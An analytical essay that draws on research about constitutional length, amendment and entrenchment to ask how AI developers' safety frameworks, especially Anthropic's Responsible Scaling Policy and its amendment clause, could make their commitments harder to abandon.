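# Detailed Technical Rules and General Principles in Entrenched Texts: What Constitutions Suggest for AI Safety Commitments

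## What it means to entrench a text, and what AI safety frameworks contain

A constitution sets up a government and limits what it may do, and in most countries it is harder to change than an ordinary law. Constitutions vary widely in how much they settle. *American Constitutional Exceptionalism Revisited* (Versteeg and Zackin, 2014) counts 7,762 words in the US Constitution, including its 27 amendments. The constitutions of the fifty American states run from under 9,000 words to almost 400,000, according to *The Dead Hand's Grip* (Brown, 2023). Vermont's is the shortest, at 8,565 words. *State Constitutions* (The Book of the States, 2018) puts Alabama's at 388,882. The recompiled text that Alabama's voters approved in 2022 still has 373,000 words, according to *Number and length of state constitutions and proposed and adopted amendments* (Dinan and the Council of State Governments, 2024),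 which makes it about 48 times as long as the federal document. State constitutions also change far more often, and Californians have adopted 542 amendments to theirs, which dates from 1879.

AI companies now face the same kind of drafting problem. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first of what people now call safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. These policies mix general aims with thresholds, tests, safeguards and procedures. Anyone who wants a framework's promises to hold once they become inconvenient has to decide which parts to make hard to change, and how to word those parts so that they are still worth keeping years later.

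### Entrenchment

An entrenched text is deliberately made harder to change than the ordinary decisions of the same body. A statute that parliament can change by simple majority is not entrenched, even if majorities are hard to find, because all its other statutes can be changed the same way.

Drafters have a few common ways to entrench a text. They can require a supermajority, a fixed share of votes well above half, or the consent of a second body. Article V of the US Constitution does both. Two-thirds of each house of Congress normally propose an amendment, and three-quarters of the states must then ratify it. Dinan (2026), in *State constitutional amendment processes and development of state declarations of rights*, calls that route "relatively inaccessible". Drafters can also require a referendum, as every state except Delaware does according to Ballotpedia's *Constitutional amendments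 since 2003*. Or they can impose a waiting period. Ballotpedia reports that each chamber of Wisconsin's legislature has to pass a proposed amendment in two consecutive sessions, which gives short-lived enthusiasm time to fade.

None of these devices guarantees much by itself. By Ballotpedia's count, voters approved 1,068 of the 1,489 state constitutional amendments put before them between 2003 and 2025, or 71.7%. A referendum is therefore a real but low barrier to amendment, and entrenchment is best thought of as a matter of degree.

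Entrenchment can make a promise credible. Versteeg and Zackin recount a well-known argument to this effect from the economic historians Douglass North and Barry Weingast, who studied seventeenth-century England. A weak monarch could stay in power by promising the nobility that their property was safe, but the nobility had little reason to trust a promise that the Crown could withdraw at will. Entrenchment also protects mistakes as firmly as good decisions. Edmund Randolph, a delegate to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, wanted the draft to contain "essential principles only", because he feared making permanent what ought to adapt to "times and events".

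A text can bind people in power without being entrenched. Versteeg and Zackin argue that most constitutions, including those of the American states, do this by giving officials very specific instructions that are revised often. They are describing what constitution-makers do and don't claim that this design is better. Their argument matters here because it separates how hard a text is to change from how detailed it is, two properties that are easily confused.

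### Rules, principles and length

A rule specifies in advance what is required, so applying it takes little judgement. A principle, which lawyers often call a standard, states an aim or a general duty and leaves its application to later judgement. Versteeg and Zackin cite a rule in Costa Rica's constitution that public spending on education may not fall below 6% of gross domestic product a year. An accountant can check compliance with that rule. If the constitution instead required the state to fund its schools adequately, that would be a principle, and someone with authority would have to decide what "adequately" means.

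The difference is one of degree, since somebody must still decide what counts as spending on education. But the two clauses fail in different ways. Six per cent may turn out to be the wrong number for a country with few children, and the state would still be bound by it. The word "adequately" can't become wrong in that way, but it may come to require almost nothing.

Strictly speaking, specificity is how much detail a text gives on each matter it covers. Researchers usually measure it by counting words, and Brown treats length and specificity as the same thing. A word count is convenient, but it mixes three things.

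One of them is scope, the range of topics covered. Germany's constitution of 1871 gave a quarter of its space to the telegraph and the railroad, as Ginsburg (2010) notes in *Constitutional Specificity, Unwritten Understandings and Constitutional Agreement*. Alabama's has provisions on catfish, swine and goats, and some of its length comes from local amendments that each apply to a single county.

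Constitutions also differ in detail, meaning how much they settle about a given subject. The US Constitution sets up the federal courts in 291 words, by Versteeg and Zackin's count. Alabama's constitution uses almost 3,000 words to set up the state's courts, and Ecuador's uses almost 4,000. The drafters in Alabama and Ecuador settled more about their courts, even though those courts don't do a wider range of work than the federal ones.

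Wordiness also affects a constitution's length. In Ginsburg's sample of national constitutions, the median length is 25,046 words in common-law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, and 8,505 in civil-law countries, whose systems descend from continental Europe's. Ginsburg attributes the greater length of common-law constitutions to drafting habits, since many of them began as acts of parliament granting independence, and British statutes are longer than continental ones. Some of the gap may still reflect extra detail rather than style.

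Ginsburg also measured scope by counting how many of 49 topics each constitution addresses, and found that it is not closely related to length. Japan's 1946 constitution and Thailand's 1997 constitution both cover a great deal, but Japan's gives little detail, while Thailand's describes the committees that are to select the members of each watchdog agency. Ginsburg acknowledges that he still cannot tell whether long constitutions are long because of scope or because of detail, and he uses "specificity" for the two combined.

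Safety frameworks cover few topics. Anthropic's current policy, for example, names four capability thresholds and contains nothing comparable to the catfish provision in Alabama's constitution. Findings about long constitutions therefore apply to safety frameworks only to the extent that length reflects detail rather than the number of topics covered.

### The five layers of an if-then commitment

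The typical promise in a safety framework is an if-then commitment that the developer will adopt given safeguards, or stop, if a model reaches a given capability threshold. In the first RSP, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes it, Anthropic defined levels of capability, attached a set of mitigations to each, and committed to pause if it could not put the mitigations in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still centered on a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

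Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version in effect since 8 July 2026, is looser. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to follow the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The policy still pairs thresholds with safeguards. Its entry on known types of chemical and biological weapons, read together with its provisions on risk reporting, can be divided into five layers.

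| Layer | The question it answers | Chemical and biological weapons of known kinds, RSP 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to avoid | What must not happen? | Catastrophic damage from such weapons in the hands of individuals or small groups |
| Capability threshold | At what level of ability does the danger call for action? | The system can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and deploy them |
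| Evaluation method | How does anyone find out whether a model is there? | No fixed test; Anthropic documents the evaluations it ran on each model and their results |
| Required safeguards | What must the developer then have in place? | Filters on the model, access controls, attempts to break the developer's own defences, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and security controls |
| Procedure for deciding | Who judges all this, and when? | In-house experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months; the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer rule on it, then inform the board |

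The wording varies considerably from layer to layer. The threshold is a principle with an example. The undergraduate degree illustrates the kind of person in question, but what counts as "significantly help" is a matter of judgement. The safeguards have a minimum standard. Anthropic undertakes to keep its filters at least as robust as its initial Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier set of programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The details may change as long as the protection does not weaken. This is a sensible way to write a rule about technology, provided that someone can compare the strength of two different filters.

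The evaluation method is the layer with the least detail. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific advance detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its first RSP did set a figure for elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do before judging it. Testers were to spend 1% of compute on it. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that figure with a requirement to match the efforts it expects from potential adversaries. This is the same contrast as in the Costa Rican case, between a fixed percentage and an adequate effort.

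Most of the remaining numbers concern procedure. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted Risk Report, and Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. The main exception is the threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic will treat it as met if, for instance, its models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost.

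A company could entrench any one of these layers and leave the other four open to ordinary revision. It could bind itself to publish a report twice a year and stay free to rewrite every threshold in it. It could promise never to drop below a certain level of protection and say nothing about tests. But the effect of entrenching one layer depends on who controls the layers that can still be changed. If a company entrenches the threshold but not the evaluation method, whoever chooses the test has a large say in whether any model ever counts as having crossed the threshold. If the company entrenches only the test, it can still move the threshold.

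### Who can change the policy today

Version 3.4 has its own amendment clause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect part of its board. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

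This is weak protection compared with the devices that constitution-makers use. The clause requires no supermajority, no vote by anyone outside the company's governing bodies, and no waiting period, since publication on the effective date is enough. The Trust comes closest to a second body, but Anthropic has to consult it and does not need its consent. This looks deliberate, because the same policy gives the Trust a veto elsewhere. The Trust must approve the choice of external reviewers and, along with the board, any Risk Report in which Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other developers already impose.

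The requirement that proposals come from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer slows down a director who wants a change, but it leaves the initiative with the managers whom the policy is supposed to restrain. The amendment clause is also part of the policy, so the same people could rewrite it by the same route. When only a board protects a text, the text's stability depends on the board's. Anthropic's board may soon have new shareholders to consider, since the company launched the roadshow for its initial public offering on 10 November 2026, according to its *Announcements* page.

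The policy's history fits this reading. Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times in under three years, and in February 2026 it dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Writers on constitutions have long used this image for entrenchment. It comes from Ulysses, who had his crew bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that since the company "can change the contents at any time", everything depends on trust.

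AI safety frameworks are currently barely entrenched. Publication and the change log make it difficult for Anthropic to weaken the RSP unnoticed, and a company that weakens its policy publicly damages its reputation. But the risk of embarrassment is a weak constraint, and it has already failed to preserve the most important promise in the RSP. Anthropic is open about the policy's status, calling it a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish their frameworks as company policies, which they can rewrite. It remains an open question which layers of these frameworks could be entrenched, and in what words.

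## Why detailed constitutions are amended more often

American state constitutions average 1.3 formal amendments a year, according to Marshfield (2020), more than ten times the federal rate. This is partly because the states' amendment procedures are much easier than Article V's. But the rate also varies among states. Brown (2018), in *The Role of Constitutional Features in Judicial Review*, reports that individual states adopted between 2 and 127 amendments over twenty years. Their constitutions differed about tenfold in length, even excluding Alabama's. Researchers who compare such texts generally find that longer ones change more often, and they attribute this to how detailed clauses age.

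### From a fixed policy to an amendment

People who win a policy usually want to keep it, but the next legislature may repeal a statute. According to an Independent Institute review of Dinan's book on state constitutional politics, supporters of rules on local self-government, regulatory commissions and redistricting added them to state constitutions by amendment because they thought a constitution more secure than a statute. Policy detail gets into constitutions in this way. In their post *When more is less*, the political scientists George Tsebelis and Dominic Nardi warn of provisions that lock governments into policies nobody elsewhere would regard as constitutional questions.

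When circumstances change or voters want something else, a legislature can replace a policy set by statute, but if the policy is in the constitution, a new statute that contradicts it is invalid. Judges can sometimes reinterpret an old clause, but that works best when the wording is loose, and a figure or a list leaves them little room. For example, the Texas constitution allows bingo for charitable purposes (Huber, 2024). Suppose the legislature wanted to let a sports club run bingo nights to pay for its own clubhouse. If the constitution permits bingo for charity only, neither a statute nor an honest reading of "charitable" would allow this, so it would require an amendment.

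State constitutional amendments usually come from the legislature, whose members can propose one when they find that the constitution prevents them from passing a law. Brown reports that 89% of the amendments states adopted between 1994 and 2013 came from their legislatures. Even in the eighteen states where citizens can propose amendments by petition, the figure was 75%.

The amendment tends to make the text longer. A legislature that wants to allow bingo for sports clubs will probably add them to the list of permitted purposes, and it will face the same problem when the next group asks. It could delete the clause and leave bingo to ordinary law, but then the charities would lose the protection they fought for. Tsebelis (2025), in *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length*, nevertheless recommends deletion, arguing that it is more efficient to drop a provision that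 has become a hindrance than to replace it.

Alabama is an extreme case of this cycle. Brown explains that the state has an unusual requirement that many county-level policies go into its constitution. A county that wants to change one of these policies needs a constitutional amendment, which then becomes part of the text. Alabama amends its constitution far more often than any other state. Brown put the document at 375,000 words at the end of 2015, and the Book of the States gave a count nearly 14,000 words higher in 2018. If the two counts are comparable, Alabama added almost twice the length of the US Constitution in two or three years. Brown leaves Alabama out of his statistics because most of its amendments concern county business, and the scale of its problem is not typical.

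Length alone doesn't start this cycle, because a constitution could be long but full of aspirations that put no specific obligation on the government. For example, many constitutions written since the Second World War include a right to work, which Tsebelis classes as an aspiration, and nobody has to amend it when unemployment rises. Tsebelis thinks that in practice long constitutions contain more real restrictions. He points to the amendments themselves as evidence, since politicians rarely bother to amend a clause that doesn't restrict them.

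### What researchers have measured

The political scientist Donald Lutz argued in 1994 that longer constitutions need more amendments because they contain more provisions. Tsebelis traces this explanation to Lutz and several other earlier writers. Lutz examined all amendments to the constitutions of the fifty states since 1776, then checked the patterns against 32 national constitutions. He found that the amendment rate depended on the length of the text and the difficulty of the amendment procedure. An equation combining the two came close to the rates he observed across countries.

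In *The Dead Hand's Grip*, Brown argues that detailed constitutions restrict what state governments may do, which pushes states to amend them more often. His data give the length of every state constitution except Alabama's at two-year intervals over twenty years. This lets him follow each constitution as it grows or shrinks, sometimes by thousands of words between measurements. He finds that longer constitutions lead to more amendments and more litigation.

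The best-known international study, *A Long Constitution is a (Positively) Bad Constitution* (Tsebelis and Nardi, 2016), covers members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. It reports that longer constitutions are both more rigid, meaning harder to amend under their own rules, and amended more often. This is puzzling, because one would expect countries with stricter rules to amend less.

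The evidence that longer constitutions are more rigid is weaker than it looks. After their article appeared online in 2014, Tsebelis and Nardi published a correction apologising for a figure that did not properly summarise their data. They also withdrew a paragraph that cited the figure as proof that long constitutions are both more rigid and more often amended. The replacement figure covers 30 countries. It puts rigidity and amendment frequency on a common scale, combines them into one number, and plots that number against length. The relationship is positive and statistically significant (p = 0.011, against the 0.001 level claimed for the original). But the combined number can rise with length even if only one of its parts does. Tsebelis and Nardi acknowledge that the result would hold even if longer constitutions were slightly less rigid, but they maintain that in their data each part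 rises with length separately.

Tsebelis has since rebuilt the argument on more countries and a better measure of rigidity. The measure starts from what he calls veto players, the bodies whose agreement an amendment needs, and takes account of how many there are and how large a majority each requires. From a country's rigidity he estimates how often it should be expected to amend. He then subtracts this expected rate from the actual one:

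time inconsistency = actual amendment rate − amendment rate expected from the rules

Tsebelis (2017), in *The Time Inconsistency of Long Constitutions*, borrows the term "time inconsistency" from economics, where a plan is time-inconsistent if the planner will want to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out. Governments let independent central banks set interest rates because they expect to be tempted to cut them before elections. A constitution is time-inconsistent when a country makes it hard to amend and then keeps amending it anyway. His leading examples are Mexico and Brazil, which had each passed close to a hundred amendments since 1990 despite demanding amendment rules.

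In the 2025 chapter, Tsebelis finds that time inconsistency rises with the logarithm of constitutional length across 100 democracies (coefficient 0.391, standard error 0.153). The coefficient is larger for the 33 OECD countries (0.541), but with so few cases it is not statistically significant. Length accounts for about 8% of the variation among the 100 democracies, which is enough to show a tendency but far too little to predict how often a particular country will amend its constitution.

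The finding that longer constitutions are amended more often holds up, but the newer work also undercuts the claim that they are more rigid. Tsebelis reports that Brown finds no relationship between length and rigidity in the American states, and adds that his own chapter on rigidity presents none either. He also observes that the amendment rate rises more steeply with length than time inconsistency does. Since time inconsistency is the actual amendment rate minus the expected one, the expected rate must rise slightly with length, so long constitutions have, if anything, slightly easier amendment rules.

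### What a successful amendment reveals

Tsebelis and Nardi argue that if politicians keep amending long constitutions even though doing so is difficult, those constitutions must impose "actual harm on overwhelming majorities".

In a blog post on the article, Tsebelis and Nardi explain the reasoning with an imaginary assembly of seven members, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right by the policy each prefers. Any amendment needs five votes. A clause that lies anywhere from member 3 to member 5 can't be amended. Moving it to the right would take the votes of five members who stand to the right of it, and there are at most four. The same holds for a move to the left. Tsebelis and Nardi call this protected range the core. If an amendment needs six votes, the core widens to run from member 2 to member 6.

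Now suppose opinion swings hard to the right. Members 1 and 2 stay where they were, and member 3 shifts a little. Member 4 moves past member 5's old position, and members 5, 6 and 7 end up further right than any member was before. Tsebelis and Nardi remark that it's hard to imagine such a change outside a revolution. Yet under the five-vote rule the assembly can amend only the clauses in the small gap between member 3's old and new positions. Under the six-vote rule it can amend nothing, because member 2 hasn't moved and will vote no. A constitutional majority is so large that an amendment can pass only if some people who used to be content with the clause now want to change it.

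This argument is good where constitutions are hard to amend, but often they aren't. In fifteen American states, a simple majority of the legislature can propose an amendment, according to Woodward-Burns's *American Reconstitution*, and voters then approve most of the amendments they see. Tsebelis himself points out that in Mexico the majority needed to pass legislation has also happened to be large enough to amend the constitution. Mexico's many amendments may therefore be better evidence of how its parties bargain than of any harm the old clauses were doing.

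People can also want a change without having been harmed by the existing text. All seven members might favour a small improvement to a clause they could easily have lived with. Many amendments don't repair anything. Several states have added a list of rights for victims of crime, for example, and such an amendment may not show whether the existing text was too detailed. A count of amendments includes both additions like these and repairs, but only the repairs support Tsebelis and Nardi's inference.

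If long constitutions do widespread harm, economic statistics should show some of it. Tsebelis and Nardi reported in 2016 that OECD countries with longer constitutions had lower income per head and more corruption, and that the link with income persisted after they controlled for corruption. Tsebelis's later chapter does not support the finding that the link persists. Controlling for both education and corruption shrinks the coefficient on length from −0.225 to −0.025 across 70 democracies, and it is no longer significant. The same happens among the OECD countries. Corruption and length are too closely correlated for the data to separate their effects. The causation could also run either way, since corrupt founders might write privileges into the text, and honest founders might write in safeguards against corruption.

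Tsebelis considers Brown's state evidence more convincing, and he is probably right, because American states resemble one another far more than countries do. Brown finds that states with longer constitutions tend to have lower income per head, higher unemployment, more inequality and less policy innovation. To examine the direction of influence, Brown uses a Granger causality test, which checks whether past values of one series help to predict later values of another. Constitutional length helps to predict later economic performance, but not the reverse. This rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, but not a third factor that affects both. For example, a state whose politics is deteriorating might add rules to its constitution before the economic damage appears.

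### Why a much-amended constitution can last

Evidence suggests that long constitutions last longer before their countries discard them, although the points discussed so far make them look fragile.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, recorded every national constitution since 1789. They distinguish amendment, in which politicians follow the constitution's own procedure for changing it, from replacement, in which they bypass that procedure. Of the 792 constitutions they identified, 518 had been replaced and 82 formally suspended. The average lifespan was 17 years, and only 19% were expected to last 50 years. They also estimated how wars, coups and features of the text affect a constitution's risk of ending in a given year.

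Elkins and colleagues found that more detailed constitutions tend to last longer. They had expected the opposite, because specific commitments are more likely to get in the way of an ambitious president. In their full model, the longest constitution faces roughly a quarter of the shortest one's annual risk of ending. Most constitutions are much closer in length than that, and the researchers describe the longer ones as only "slightly more durable". They also caution that the way they filled gaps in their data makes marginal results less reliable.

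Ease of amendment has a much larger effect. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average has a 70% chance of surviving to age 50, compared with 13% for one that is one standard deviation harder to amend. Elkins and colleagues argue that this is because a leader who runs into a constitutional limit can change the clause if amendment is feasible, but may otherwise throw out the whole document. Getúlio Vargas threw out Brazil's constitution in 1937, when it was only three years old and would have barred his re-election. In more recent decades, presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia also wanted re-election, but they had an easier amendment procedure and used it to remove their term limits.

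Frequent amendment can therefore help a constitution last. American state constitutions are both amended often and long-lived. By Woodward-Burns's count, the states have had nearly 150 constitutions and 6,000 amendments, or about forty amendments per constitution. Their constitutions last 70 years on average, roughly four times as long as national ones. Most amendments also change little. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 characteristics and found a correlation of 0.98 between texts before and after a year of amendments, but only 0.53 between a replacement and its predecessor.

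Researchers disagree about whether detail helps US state constitutions last. Woodward-Burns cites a 1999 article in which Christopher Hammons found that longer state constitutions were more stable. Hammons's explanation was that a long constitution contains benefits for many groups, each of which has something to lose if a convention writes a new one. But Elkins and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Daniel Berkowitz and Karen Clay, which found that shorter state constitutions are more durable. The international finding, which surprised the researchers who reported it, is therefore better evidence that detail does not shorten a constitution's life, though the benefit it shows is small.

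The survival of a text is the wrong measure of whether its promises last. Brazil, Argentina and Colombia kept their constitutions but changed the term limits to suit their presidents' ambitions. Anthropic's RSP likewise remains in force without its pledge to pause. An easy amendment procedure helps a document survive by letting powerful people change or remove the clauses they find most inconvenient, and those may be the ones it was written to protect.

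### Other explanations for the pattern

Length and amendment could be linked even if detail caused no amendments. Amendments add words, so a constitution amended often for other reasons will end up long. Brazil's constitution had 41,404 words when it came into force in 1988, according to Elkins and colleagues, while Tsebelis gives its length as 68,000. The US Constitution has few amendments, but they make up about two-fifths of its words. Any study that compares today's word counts with past amendment rates will pick up some of this reverse effect.

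Tsebelis's regressions offer a partial check on whether amendments make constitutions longer. The number of amendments doesn't help explain a constitution's length once he controls for detail, which he measures as words per topic. But an amendment that adds an exception to an old clause also raises the number of words per topic, so controlling for detail may hide the effect of amendments on length. A text's length at adoption would be a fairer predictor of how often it is amended, since later amendments can't have influenced it.

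Another possibility is that easy amendment procedures lead to more detailed constitutions. Drafters are more willing to include a detailed clause if they can correct it in a few years, and interest groups have more reason to ask for one. Woodward-Burns notes that flexible state constitutions have historically been long and specific. If this were the whole explanation, long constitutions would have clearly easier amendment rules, but neither Brown nor Tsebelis finds a clear relationship between length and ease of amendment. Tsebelis concedes that measures of rigidity agree poorly with one another and predict amendment rates badly, so studies that use them could miss a real relationship.

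Ginsburg and Melton argue in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All* (2014) that a country's amendment culture, which they measure from amendment rates, predicts constitutional change better than its formal amendment rule does. Some places are used to revising their constitutions. Louisiana has had eleven, and Woodward-Burns quotes a lawyer there who ranked constitutional revision with Mardi Gras and football as part of the state's culture. People with this habit would probably write more policy into their constitution and also change it more often, even if neither caused the other.

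Distrust of politicians could have a similar effect. Brown finds that states wrote their longer constitutions mainly between 1870 and 1900, when voters had little faith in their legislatures. Such voters have a motive to constrain their representatives with detailed rules and to keep revising those rules. Versteeg and Zackin treat detail combined with regular revision as a distinct constitutional design, while Tsebelis considers it clearly worse than a short text.

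The mechanism remains plausible despite these rival explanations. It works in Alabama more or less by definition, and Brown observes the link within a group of fairly similar states. But the rival explanations mean that nobody can tell from these studies how many extra amendments a given amount of detail will cause.

Safety frameworks cover only a few topics, so it would help to know whether constitutions are amended often because of their detail or because of the range of subjects they cover. Tsebelis believes detail is the cause. His evidence is that constitutions with more words per topic are longer, but length is by definition the number of topics multiplied by the words per topic, so this result was almost inevitable. He relates time inconsistency to total length and never to detail by itself. Brown doesn't distinguish between the two, because in his view anything drafters put into a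 constitution restricts the government, whether a new subject or a further rule on an old one. The case against detail itself therefore depends more on reasoning about how a single clause ages than on the statistics, and that reasoning applies only to clauses precise enough for events to prove them wrong.

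## Who decides what general wording means

A general clause can survive changed conditions without an amendment because whoever has the authority to interpret it can change what it requires. Constitutional lawyers treat such reinterpretation as an informal kind of amendment. It helps the text last, but it gives the interpreter much of the power that would otherwise belong to the people who write and amend the text.

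### The commerce clause and child labour

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce "among the several States", in wording that has not changed since 1788. In 1916 Congress relied on this clause to stop factories that employed children under 14 from shipping their goods across state lines. Two years later, in *Hammer v. Dagenhart*, five of the nine Supreme Court justices struck the law down. They held that making goods is not commerce, and that Congress was using the shipping ban to regulate work inside the states. In 1924 Congress proposed a constitutional amendment that would have given it power over child labour, but too few states ratified it.

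They didn't need the amendment after all. Congress passed a new law in 1938, and in *United States v. Darby* (1941) the Court upheld it unanimously and overruled the 1918 decision. By then President Franklin Roosevelt had appointed five of the justices. The following year the Court went further in the case of Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer who had grown more wheat than his federal quota allowed and used much of it on his own farm. The justices upheld his penalty because many farmers doing the same would together affect the national wheat market. In 1964 the Court relied on the clause again to uphold a ban on racial discrimination by hotels. In 1995 it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, the first time in almost sixty years that it had found Congress exceeded this power.

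The states had refused to ratify a change that the Supreme Court later made by itself. Brown cites the commerce clause as an example of vague wording that lets the federal government enter new policy areas and lets judges uphold its doing so. He adds that because the federal constitution is so rarely amended, the Court must also decide how an eighteenth-century document applies to things like electronic surveillance.

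The drawback of keeping a text current this way is that judges settle questions that the men who drafted the clause and the states that ratified it did not. Five judges decided that Congress couldn't ban child labour, and a later bench decided that it could. Alexander Hamilton had promised that federal judges would have no "will but merely judgment", but Brown points to a large body of research showing that judges also respond to their own preferences, the way they are selected and pressure from other branches. A president may be able to change how a general clause is read by filling just a few vacancies on the court.

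Still, the Court was separate from Congress. Congress wanted the child labour law, and if it had been the judge of its own powers, the law would have survived in 1918. The clause could restrain Congress, for better or worse, only because another body had the final say on its meaning.

### Why drafters leave things open

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, offers a reason why drafters accept this drawback in some clauses but not others. In *Living Originalism* (2011) he describes a constitution as a framework for politics that later generations have to fill in. Drafters write a fixed rule where they want to leave no discretion, such as the rule that the president must be at least 35 or that each state has two senators. Where they want to set limits but leave the details to others, they write a standard, such as the ban on "unreasonable" searches, or a principle, such as freedom of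 speech, which judges may have to weigh against other considerations.

Balkin argues that interpreters should respect the drafters' choice between a rule and a principle. They must apply a rule as a rule, but they shouldn't turn a principle into a rule by adding the applications its drafters expected. For example, the Eighth Amendment forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and the generation that adopted it accepted whipping for theft. On Balkin's view, later generations must follow the ban but need not share the adopters' opinion of whipping.

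This account explains why a constitution mixes detailed rules with general principles. A fixed minimum age for presidents avoids a pointless argument before every election about how old is old enough, while a list of unreasonable searches drawn up in 1791 would have omitted phone taps. But drafters also write vaguely when they can't agree, and then they are passing on a dispute more than delegating a decision. It also matters who they delegate to. Balkin expects legislatures, presidents and social movements to fill in the framework along with courts, so officeholders are never the only ones deciding what it means.

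### Detailed instructions as a way to control officials

Voters who distrust every available interpreter can instead try a detailed constitution that they revise often. Versteeg and Zackin coded all US state constitutions ratified between 1776 and 2011 and compared them with data on national constitutions from the same period. Most texts in both groups are long, set out policy in detail and change often, through amendment or replacement. Both groups also commonly include rights, such as those to education and social welfare, that the US Constitution arguably omits.

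Legal scholars have often argued that states are free to fill their constitutions with minor matters and tinker with them because they are subordinate to a federal Constitution that already restrains their governments. Versteeg and Zackin reply that most independent countries write their constitutions in the same way. They suggest that the purpose of this design is to control people whom voters don't trust.

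A broad principle gives officials more room to act, and judges more room to excuse or block them, than a detailed instruction does. If a detailed instruction becomes outdated or officials find a way around it, the voters issue a new one. In a later article that Tsebelis quotes, Versteeg and Zackin write that under this arrangement "the living generation clearly acts as the principal", using "principal" in the economist's sense of a person who employs an agent to act on their behalf. On this view, voters keep control of officials through the frequent amendments that critics regard as a symptom of bad drafting.

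Versteeg and Zackin claim only that the design is rational "under some circumstances". Their reasoning suggests that it is rational only if voters pay attention, the instructions are specific enough for them to notice a breach, and amendment is easy enough for them to respond within a few years. Above all, the body that amends the text must be separate from the officials the text controls, because otherwise officials who dislike an instruction can rewrite it.

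American states meet this last condition only in part. Legislatures draft most amendments, so they strongly influence the instructions they receive. But everywhere except Delaware, voters must approve the result, so a legislature can't free itself from a limit without their consent. Judges have even less control over the text, since a court can't propose changes to a clause it dislikes.

### Tsebelis's reply

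Tsebelis, who considers this design the worse choice, describes constitution-writing as a game between the founders and later generations. The founders choose which subjects to include, how many provisions to write on each, and how difficult the provisions will be to amend. Later generations then decide whether to attempt a revision. Tsebelis looks for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every choice is still the best available when the time comes to make it. Detailed provisions that are easy to amend, and that later generations want to change, don't meet this condition. He recommends that founders entrench only rules that are widely accepted and unlikely to be overturned.

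The game seems to rest on the assumption that founders want their provisions to last. In Versteeg and Zackin's design, founders want voters to stay in charge, so a clause that restrained a governor for ten years before voters replaced it may have served its purpose. Tsebelis answers that rights and the rules of politics should be stable so that everyone knows them in advance. He quotes Supreme Court justices Antonin Scalia and William Brennan, who disagreed about most questions of interpretation but agreed that a constitution should be hard to change. This is a good argument for stable voting rights, but it's less persuasive for the many policy provisions that make state constitutions long, because hardly anyone would call those rules of politics.

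His examples of who amends constitutions are more damaging. He cites a study by Cláudio Couto and Rogério Arantes, who counted 62 amendments to Brazil's constitution in twenty years, most of them sponsored by the executive branch to carry out its own policies. In Mexico, broad coalitions of parties amend the constitution. If the executive or the governing parties write the amendments, frequent revision lets these agents write their own instructions instead of giving voters control over them. A long and flexible constitution then lacks both virtues its defenders claim for it.

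### What state courts do with detail

Brown found that courts in states with long constitutions intervene more, although one might expect them to intervene less if detailed clauses take decisions away from judges. He used a database of every case that state supreme courts heard from 1995 to 1998, more than 28,000, to count how often the court in each of 49 states struck down a state action for violating the state's constitution. The totals ranged from 0 to 16 over the four years, with an average of 4.5. He then compared them with the length and age of each constitution and the number of amendments the state had adopted between 1994 and 1997.

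The effect of amendments on court rulings is hard to isolate because rulings can also affect amendments. A state that keeps its constitution up to date gives its court fewer obsolete limits to enforce, but a court that strikes down popular laws can also provoke amendments. An ordinary regression finds no relationship, perhaps because the two effects cancel out. Brown therefore used instrumental variables, factors that affect how often a state amends its constitution but shouldn't otherwise affect its court's rulings. He chose the complexity of the legislature's amendment procedure, the number of legislators, and whether the state caps the number of amendments its legislature may put on a ballot.

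| Feature of the constitution | Change from 25th to 75th percentile | Predicted number of state actions struck down, 1995–98 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14,630 to 31,550 words | 0.9 to 6.3 |
| Amendments adopted, 1994–97 | 2 to 8 | 6.8 to 0.7 |
| Age | 37 to 129 years | 6.5 to 3.5 |

In each row, the other features are held at their median values. Brown explains the effect in the first row by arguing that a detailed constitution leaves judges less room to uphold a law that is politically desirable but technically unconstitutional. Newer constitutions cause more trouble because they contain drafting errors and fragile compromises, and because legislators and judges have no precedents to guide them. Length and amendment rate have far larger effects than the ideological distance between the court and the legislature.

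Brown tested this pattern in several ways. It also appears when he counts every case in which someone claimed a violation of the state constitution, though courts agreed in only 21% of them. The pattern weakens when he counts rulings based on the federal Constitution instead, as expected if the state texts cause it.

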